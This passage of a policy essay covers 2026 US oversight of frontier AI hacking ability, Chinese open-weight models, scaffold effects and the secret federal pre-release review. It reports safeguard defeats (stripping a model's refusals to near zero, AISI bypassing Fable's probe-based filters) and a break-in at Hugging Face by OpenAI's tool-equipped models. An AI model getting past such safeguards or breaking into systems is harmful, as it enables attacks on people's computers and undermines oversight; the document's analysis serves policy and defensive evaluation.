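State laws reach further on paper. Crowell & Moring reads them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. A Chinese company that lets people in Chicago download its model could therefore have duties under Illinois law. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American offices or assets.

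The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is on the list, which makes it harder for the company to buy American technology but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Some people expected Commerce to add other Chinese developers for distilling American models. It had not done so as of mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

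Meanwhile American companies have adopted these models widely. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They examined three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).
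- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, though it could switch most other uses almost at once.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

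Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. The chairmen also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading online collection of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a student may download a model and never use it, while one download by Airbnb can serve thousands of people a day. Spending is no better a measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing.

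These companies want cheap models they can adapt, and have few American ones to choose from. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Running a Chinese model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged, but the model itself could still have hidden weaknesses.

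How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on which abilities are measured. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI judged Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable in general as GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

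AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, got a similar result in its own tests. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises, which put it four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since beaten GLM-5.2 in CAISI's hacking tests.

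The chairmen described a more worrying result from September. An American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, then five months old. According to their report, testers reduced the new model's refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3 and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen concluded that the United States could no longer count on a safe six-month lead in hacking.

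That conclusion is reasonable, though the comparison covers only one skill, and American developers had released stronger models than Mythos Preview by September. They also use unreleased models internally, so a gap measured from public launches understates their lead. But an attacker doesn't need the best model. If a downloadable one can break into a hospital's computers, the American lead matters little to the hospital.

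A short lag also limits what federal review can achieve, because officials can't assume that withholding one American model from the public will keep its abilities from attackers for long. But examining a new American model shows officials roughly what anyone may be able to download within half a year, and they can use that time to help software makers and utilities repair the flaws such a model would find.

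The chairmen made 12 recommendations, most aimed at those who use the models. They include a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Bot Mutiny, the bar would also cover the government's own systems and include a narrow waiver process. The chairmen also want the federal government to test Chinese models systematically and back an American effort to build open-weight alternatives.

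Another proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, with a common standard for recording where each came from. This would address cases like Composer 2, whose customers could not easily learn which model they were using. It would work best for honest suppliers because, as the chairmen note, a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and put it inside another product, after which it is hard to trace.

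Congress has not enacted these proposals, which come from two committee chairmen. They are more practical than trying to license a developer in Beijing, because the government can choose its own suppliers and set conditions for contractors. They would reduce dependence on Chinese models but do little about deliberate misuse. The chairmen cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on buying Chinese models would not have stopped that attacker from downloading one.

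## Whether the danger lies in the model or in the tools built on it

The attacker who broke into the South Korean banks reportedly used a hacking tool as well as a model. The June order and the state laws single out powerful models, but some security specialists think the tools matter at least as much. If they are right, officials could examine every leading model and still miss much of the danger.

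### Two arguments about what to examine

The argument for examining models runs as follows:

- Models get their dangerous abilities mostly from training.
- Safeguards outside the weights can fail.
- There are only a few leading models, but far too many tools to inspect.
- Officials should therefore examine the model.

Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview fit this argument. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, whose author tests companies' security by attacking their systems, quotes this statement and finds some support for it.

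The argument for examining tools starts from what happens after training:

- A model alone only produces output.
- Before it can do harm, someone has to connect it to tools, give it permissions and set it a task.
- The same model performs very differently in different scaffolds.
- Officials should therefore examine the complete system, or regulate how people use it.

Stanislav Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that competitors can get access to a good model more easily than they can copy a good scaffold. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells such a system. He was writing about who can find software flaws, but his claim also matters for regulation, because restricting Mythos achieves less if other models can do the same work in a good scaffold.

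A model alone only produces output, but that output can be working attack code, which a person can copy from a chat window and run, then paste the error message back. Connecting a model to tools is also easy. One of the scaffolds tested below is only 1,344 lines long, and an AI model wrote successive versions of it. Officials who examine a model without tools should therefore assume somebody will soon add them.

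Harm can also occur when no user wants it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But OpenAI had given its models tools and a task, so the incident supports the claim that tools matter.

Only the most capable models are few in number, since anyone can make new versions of an open-weight model. Inspecting every scaffold would still be much harder than inspecting models, because a programmer can write a new scaffold in a day and never show it to anyone. The remaining factual question is how much of the ability comes from training and how much from the scaffold.

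### One model in different scaffolds

The most direct evidence on hacking comes from Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*. They ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 challenges from Cybench. In each challenge, an agent must break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. All five scaffolds had the same time limit on a given challenge.

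| Scaffold | Solved, out of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex, from OpenAI | 15 | $1,713 |
| Vibe, from Mistral | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI, from Alias Robotics | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI, from Alias Robotics | 7 | $727 |
| All except Vibe, sharing their findings | 19 | $5,480 |

The best scaffolds solved about twice as many challenges as the worst, and different scaffolds solved different challenges. GCAI, the 1,344-line scaffold, solved two that Claude Code and Codex did not solve in the time allowed. The four scaffolds in the combined system solved 17 challenges between them when working separately, and 19 when they could exchange findings.

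Some of the gap is due to budget, because CAI stopped after spending $10 or taking 100 turns on a challenge and the others did not have those limits. Each scaffold apparently made only one attempt per challenge, so luck may account for some differences. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model, two of the scaffolds and the combined system that performed best. They deliberately chose a mid-level model, because a leading one would have solved the easier challenges in any scaffold. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how much a scaffold would add to Mythos.

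*SWE-Test* (2026) found a similar effect in a flaw-finding test, in which a model had to work out an input that would make a program run a particular branch of its code. Kimi-K2.6 passed 16.7% of the time in its maker's scaffold, Kimi Code, but 3.7% in a neutral one, Terminus 2. Qwen3.7-Max went from 13.3% in its maker's scaffold to zero in Terminus 2. Kimi made more tool calls in Terminus 2, so its better result in Kimi Code did not come simply from doing more. These percentages rest on small numbers, since Kimi produced 10 successful inputs in its maker's scaffold and 1 in Terminus 2, while Qwen produced 8 and 0.

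Research outside hacking gives a rough comparison of how much the model and the scaffold matter. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed published results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software, and estimated separate effects for 10 scaffolds and 7 models. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 37.6 percentage points, and the best and worst models by 47.9. But these ranges depend on which scaffolds and models the researchers include. Adding one very bad scaffold, for example, would make scaffolds look more important.

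### Different models in one scaffold

The reverse experiment, which varies the model and keeps the scaffold the same, strongly supports the case for examining models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported a test in which three models had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The models started from flaws that an earlier model had found, and the browser ran without its outer layers of protection. Each model made 250 attempts. Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 88.4% of them, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but could rarely finish the attack.

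Anthropic also used ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for successive steps towards taking over V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. On 41 flaws, with every model using the benchmark's own scaffold, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44. In one version of the test, the scaffold prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, which raised Mythos 5's average only from 10.44 to 10.75. But this was a small change, and redesigning the scaffold might have had a larger effect.

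Although a developer ran these tests on its own models, they show that a scaffold in which one model succeeds nearly nine times in ten may be almost useless to another. *ExploitGym* (2026), an outside benchmark, also put Mythos Preview ahead, with 157 successful attacks against 120 for GPT-5.5. But it ran each model in its recommended scaffold, so the difference could come from the models or the scaffolds.

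The model's advantage also depends on the task. Anthropic gave its models descriptions of known flaws and asked them to reproduce each one. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. That gap is about 6 points, compared with 80 points on the Firefox attacks. A weaker model with a good scaffold may therefore come close to Mythos at finding flaws but remain far behind at exploiting them.

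### Attempts to repeat Mythos's discoveries

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, other researchers tested whether ordinary models could find the same flaws. Fort showed eight cheap or small models the function (a short section of a program) that contained a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time, spotted the flaw from a single request. Only one of the eight recovered the whole explanation of a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

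The experiment left out the hardest part of the work, which is deciding where to look in a large program. Fort's OpenBSD request even told the models to consider what happens when the numbers that label network data wrap around to zero, which was central to the flaw. Fort acknowledged these hints and argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way, but his first experiment did not test that.

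A critic pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after FreeBSD's maintainers had fixed it. Fort gave six models the fixed version three times each. Only one classified it as safe every time, and three never did. A model that reports nonexistent flaws so often would be little use for searching a whole operating system unless something else checked its reports. Fort reasonably sees this as another reason the scaffold matters, but it also means that his eight-out-of-eight result greatly overstates what the models could do alone.

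Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the search harder by giving five models the whole file containing each flaw. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, ran each model eight times. None fully identified either flaw. Only two of the 40 attempts on the FreeBSD file, both by GPT-5.4, made the right function the main finding. When Semgrep supplied only the vulnerable function, the three leading commercial models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time. They improved because Semgrep had narrowed the search for them.

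*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) held the scaffold fixed and varied the model. For each of six flaws linked to Mythos, each model got the right file, tools for reading code, and three attempts. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The paper's identifier for the Claude model is dated May 2025, so that result may belong to a much older model. The tools were also modest, and a 15-minute limit on each stage may have cut off attempts that would have succeeded.

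Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw by running Mythos Preview through its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, at a total cost of under $20,000. A fair test of a cheaper model would let it search as widely.

In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that sent the entire core of FreeBSD and of OpenBSD to cheap models piece by piece, without anyone selecting the code. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort did not claim that it found the OpenBSD one. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a more elaborate scaffold that works out what a program is supposed to do and looks for places where it might not do it. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, this scaffold found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had found first. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39, though the researchers already knew the flaw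 was there.

Previously unknown flaws are better evidence because nobody can give hints about them. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, reports finding some in widely used software with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. In its scaffold, one agent reads a log of the work so far and decides which specialist agent to run next. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts more than 200 publicly recorded flaws that AISLE has found with widely available or open-source-derived models.

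Comparisons on real software support both views. A scan of the download program cURL with Mythos found one minor flaw, and AISLE later found six more in the repaired code. But Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. cURL is small and many people had already checked it, whereas a browser has far more places to look for flaws.

These results undermine any claim that only Mythos could find serious flaws, but they do not show that a scaffold can replace it. Nobody in these experiments used a small model to build attacks like the ones Mythos built, and Fort accepts that building them may depend more on the model. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on flaws already made public and similarly concluded that the main ingredients were widely available but that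 getting them to work reliably was still hard.

### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic's system card describes the safeguards that set Fable apart. When someone sends a request to Fable, a small program called a probe checks the model's internal calculations for signs of hacking. If it finds any, a second AI model decides whether to block the exchange. If the exchange is blocked, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's services.

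A person who asks Fable to attack a browser is therefore likely to get an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable is no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8 and did not publish separate hacking scores for it. Two officials could accurately report very different success rates on the Firefox attacks if one tested the model without safeguards and the other tested the Fable product. The first would measure about 88%, and the second would expect something close to Opus 4.8's 9%.

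The difference between those figures is only as reliable as the safeguards. On ExploitBench, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model had usually done some work by then. Anthropic also used an automated attacker to try to trick its models into doing short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards. But Britain's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to find a way to make Fable answer single hacking questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one.

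This supports the claim that safeguards can fail, but failure is a matter of degree. A safeguard that experts need days to partly defeat will stop most criminals but may not stop an intelligence service. A reviewer of Fable would therefore need to know how capable the model is without safeguards and how much skill and time it takes to bypass them. The Commerce Department's June letter named both models, although an approved security firm using Mythos and a member of the public using Fable had access to very different things.

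Anthropic can create further versions by changing the safeguards, without new training. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, described plans to give some researchers a version of Fable with the biology safeguards removed and the hacking safeguards still on. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reported that the two share the same weights. Fable 5.1 lets ordinary users look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 was more likely to block.

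The September launch also gave customers other than vetted partners indirect access to Mythos. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to check, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every customer on the Enterprise plan. These customers can use the model only through the product, which limits them to scanning and repair. That limit makes the model safer in this case, so an official who knew only that the product contained Mythos would overestimate the danger.

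### How a model and its tools combine

The experiments best fit the view that the danger depends on the combination of model and tool, rather than on either alone. A good tool may add little to one model and a lot to another.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Spots simple flaws in code that a person selects, with many false alarms | Searches whole programs and finds real flaws, but seldom completes a difficult attack |
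| Stronger model | Explains subtle flaws and writes attack code, but a person has to run and correct it | Finds a flaw, writes an attack, tests it and tries again with little help |

Suppose the weaker model completes 2% of a set of attacks without tools and 10% with them, while the stronger one completes 15% without tools and 85% with them. The tools add 8 percentage points to the weaker model's rate and 70 to the stronger model's. Switching to the stronger model adds 13 points without tools and 75 with them. Because the effect of the tools depends on the model, and the effect of the model depends on the tools, the 85% can't be divided into a share from each.

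There is some evidence that real systems behave this way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general research questions. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a better one. Anthropic reported a similar result in a card game, where letting the model keep notes in files helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8.

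Better models can also make some tools unnecessary. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra help from their scaffolds, while Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen. So a stronger model may need less help with an old task and still gain more from tools on a harder one. None of these three examples involved hacking. It would be useful to run the same experiment on hacking tasks, with Mythos and a much weaker model in several scaffolds.

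The scaffold can change how a model works as well as how often it succeeds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared scaffolds on reproducing published research and concluded that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". Opus 4.6 read its answer from an image of a chart in 3% of runs in Claude Code and in 31% in another scaffold.

### Regulating use

If danger depends on the combination of model and tools, lawmakers could leave models alone and regulate what people do with them, an approach called use-based regulation. For example, a rule might require a water utility to have an engineer approve each change to the chemical dosing of drinking water before an AI agent makes it. The rule would apply to any model in any scaffold, and nobody would have to predict which models might be dangerous. The EU's AI Act has such rules for AI systems used in areas such as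 hiring and credit.

Such rules suit organisations that regulators can identify and inspect, but they do much less to stop criminals. Breaking into a bank's computers is already illegal, with or without an AI model, and someone willing to break that law will probably ignore another one about AI. Rules on use therefore work well against careless accidents, but they are a poor substitute for examining a model that could help attackers.

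Rules on how people use models also face a constitutional objection in the United States. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that a person using a language model is both speaker and listener, so these rules restrict expression, and Congress probably lacks the power to make them. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that governments already regulate many activities that involve speech. He also predicts that if courts did block controls on use, the government would instead restrict the training of powerful models or people's access to them. Byrne's argument could then lead to tighter control of models, which is the opposite of what he wants.

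Byrne's objection is stronger against some rules than others. A ban on asking a model about software flaws would restrict a conversation and hinder the people who repair those flaws. A rule about what an AI agent may do to a water supply mainly concerns the water supply. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers, thinks his approach avoids the problem because it regulates how a company behaves, not what its models produce.

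### What reviewers should test

A reviewer who wants to know what a model can do should test it with tools and in more than one scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max scored zero on one test in the Terminus 2 scaffold but sometimes passed it in its maker's scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold largely reshuffled the ranking of models on some tests, while on others the ranking hardly changed. It recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model, and the actual combination of model and scaffold to judge a system that people will use.

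In tests for a dangerous ability, a model's best result matters more than its average. If one scaffold out of four lets a model break into a system, attackers will use that one. Officials should include the developer's own scaffold, since models often do best in it. *AgencyBench* (2026), a test of long office and programming tasks, found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's scaffold than in the researchers' general-purpose one. Small differences between scaffolds may be due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed a model's result by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but repeating the same test could change it by about 2.

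Testing several scaffolds takes time and money, but officials can reuse some of the work. They can test a model thoroughly once without safeguards, then separately test the safeguards and permissions of each product that uses the same weights. For Anthropic's September launch, this would have meant one test of ability for Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Security, followed by a separate check of what users could get from each. Officials would have learned little about Claude Security from testing Fable 5.1 alone, because Claude Security's customers use the same model under different limits. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards matters most, since users can remove them.

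Even a thorough test covers only the scaffolds available at the time. Programmers will build better ones, and a model that could not complete an attack in June may be able to in December with the same weights. Officials would need to retest important models when a much better scaffold appears, including models that have been on sale for months.

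## How the federal review has worked since June 2026

Testing a model in several scaffolds takes time, but Executive Order 14409 gives officials at most 30 days with a model before the developer's partners get it. On 26 June, 24 days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This was the first major test of the arrangement, and officials had not yet finished writing the procedure.

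### The procedure in the order

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified hacking test and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to lead the work. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through NIST.

A developer begins by asking the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

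If the order covers the model, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The Federal Register text calls for "appropriate" protection of the developer's secrets, including against leaks by insiders. It doesn't specify whether officials would use the model through an API or receive its weights, and it sets no pass mark. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed a clear answer by the end of the 30 days.

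The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together. Organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might benefit, because Section 2 of the order tells CISA to help them get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The procedure ends once the partners have the model. The order has no rule about how long they may have it before the public does, and no official is responsible for approving the public launch.

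Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be used to create a licensing requirement. A developer would struggle to enforce that clause or the 30-day limit in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### The draft Trump dropped in May

The final order is milder than a draft with a 90-day review period that Trump abandoned on 21 May. According to *New AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, technology leaders were "already assembled at the White House for a signing ceremony".

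Accounts disagree about whether the May draft would have made review mandatory. The government is still keeping secret a seven-page draft that might help answer this. It is dated 24 May, three days after Trump dropped the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The draft includes a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Lawyers would have had more to discuss if review were mandatory, but they check voluntary programmes too, so the discussion doesn't settle the question.

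### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the strongest model, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch and, at their request, was starting with "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

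Officials had some reason for concern about Sol. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser's engine, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In other tests on browsers, Sol found flaws and worked out parts of attacks but did not complete a full attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell below the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety rules, but acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools.

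The need to limit the whole family is less clear. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well overall as the older GPT-5.5 and cost half as much. But all three models became better at hacking when they had more computing power for reasoning, so an overall comparison may understate how much Terra could help an attacker.

About 20 customers had approval to use the model at first, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Accounts differ on how they were chosen. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. But Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cites The Information.

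The government's records fit Altman's version better. They include 28 messages to AI labs, the earliest dated 25 June, naming partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials took the names from customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director. It seems that a developer proposes customers and the government decides which of them may have the model early. Bot Mutiny notes that the government is withholding the messages themselves, so this reading depends on short descriptions in an index.

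The restrictions lasted 13 days. On the evening of 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would open all three models to the public on 9 July and widen the preview worldwide immediately, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared the launch.

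| Stage | What the order provides | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the model is covered | The NSA's director decides, using a classified test | The test was not due until 1 August |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before partners | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand |
| Choice of partners | Developer and government together | About 20 customers, apparently cleared one by one |
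| From partners to the public | No procedure | 13 days, until Commerce cleared the launch |

The government's most visible decision was therefore about a stage that the order doesn't cover, and it came from a department with only a consulting role under section 3. Altman had discussed the launch on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who twelve days earlier had used export law to make Anthropic restrict its best models. Because the rules were secret, outsiders can't tell what officials learned in those 13 days that made them willing to let everyone use the models.

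### Later launches

The lists of approved partners continued until at least 17 September, the date of the latest message in the government's index. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra during that period, on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). The rollout may have been phased because of the order's partner stage, but the index does not identify the models, and companies also phase launches for their own reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

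By November the public launch looked more ordinary. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool and its API at the same time. Paying users could start that day. Officials could still have finished their review before the launch, and some partners could have had the model for weeks without the public knowing.

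The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also released in November. A smooth launch could mean that a model passed the review, that the order did not cover it, or that the developer never submitted it.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the National Cyber Director's office went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

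The White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner found the same on 13 October.

The framework exempts open-weight models, at least for now, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and two people at the August meeting whose accounts 高 relayed. This is an odd gap, because nobody can withdraw published weights. But the exemption avoids putting American open-weight developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, which would have ignored the review.

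The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The group also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the programme rested on. It sued four agencies and White House offices on 1 September. The group's case summary, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), lists a motion for a preliminary injunction, which would speed up the government's response.

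Protect Democracy argued in its *Complaint* (2026) that speed mattered because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. Each launch could bring new decisions about who gets access, under rules that the public can't check. The group asked for the ordinary rules around the classified hacking test and its threshold, such as the terms on which companies take part, but not for the test or threshold themselves.

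On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including the framework itself, which is dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Its grounds for withholding the framework include the national security exemption, and it warned in its letter of "grave damage" if the information got out.

That is hard to reconcile with an August statement by an unnamed White House official. According to the complaint, the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified and added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the August statement may have been wrong or incomplete. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

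### Is it licensing?

Critics with quite different politics think the voluntary programme is really a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The paper cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof of a prediction its author made when Trump signed the order, that the order would create "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Worse, the paper adds, not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

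In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) argues that federal intervention looked like a policy for the industry once officials had limited GPT-5.6, a model from Anthropic's main competitor. When they had acted only against Anthropic, they might have been singling out one company with which they were already in dispute.

Conner makes the fullest case that the review amounts to licensing, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Commerce forced one company's models off the market, a second company then limited its launch on request, and officials later gave that company the "green light", as Axios put it. Conner thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model,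 and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate, but objects that the president can do this alone and in secret.

The administration's reply rests mainly on the text of the order, which describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing power. OpenAI's conduct gives this some support. The company said it chose the limited preview because it considered this "the strongest path to broader availability". It also wrote publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, and still got its approval within two weeks.

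The best test of whether a programme is voluntary is what happens to a company that declines, and only one known case comes close. According to David Sacks, Anthropic refused in June to fix a weakness in Fable or withdraw the model, and the export letter followed. That case differs from a pre-release review because Fable was already on sale and officials were reacting to a particular flaw. Even so, OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, and could reasonably expect similar treatment if it went ahead without approval.

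The critics are right that, in practice, OpenAI needed permission that summer. The programme is still not licensing in the strict sense, because no published rule made it unlawful for OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the open-weight exemption leaves part of the industry outside it. It may be better described as a system of "soft compliance", the term used by Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In such a system, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

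Waiting because officials asked can be worse for a developer than needing a licence, because there is no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal. A drug company knows what evidence the Food and Drug Administration expects and can challenge a refusal in court. The evidence for de facto licensing of AI models is much stronger for June and July than for the autumn. If a developer launched a covered model without showing it to officials and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence for the administration's account.

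### How much delay is 30 days?

OpenAI objected that the preview kept its best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computers against attack. A full 30-day review would take up about 40% of the average gap between three of the company's releases, which was 72 days. GPT-5.6 reached its first outside customers on 26 June, GPT-6 Astra began its rollout 69 days later, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days after that.

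A partner stage as long as GPT-5.6's would bring the total to 43 days, or 60% of the gap. With the May draft's 90 days, the next model would have been ready before officials finished reviewing the previous one.

These figures make the delay look worse than it is. A company keeps working on its next model during a review, so a fixed wait delays every launch but doesn't reduce the number of launches per year. Part of the wait can also overlap with work the company would do anyway. OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before the June preview, and officials could test at the same time.

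Delay does more harm when a competitor doesn't have to wait. In June, the strongest Chinese open-weight model was about four months behind American models in hacking, so a 30-day wait would shorten that lead in public products by about a quarter. Defenders would have less time to repair software before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. Early access for partners is meant to solve this problem, but 20 customers can protect only a small part of the world's software.

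The schedule may be harder for the government than for the companies. If three developers each released a covered model every 72 days and each review took the full 30 days, officials would have 90 days of review to complete in every 72-day period. They would nearly always be examining at least one model, and often two. CAISI is small, so it would be under pressure to shorten reviews or test less thoroughly.

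### Do secret rules favour large companies?

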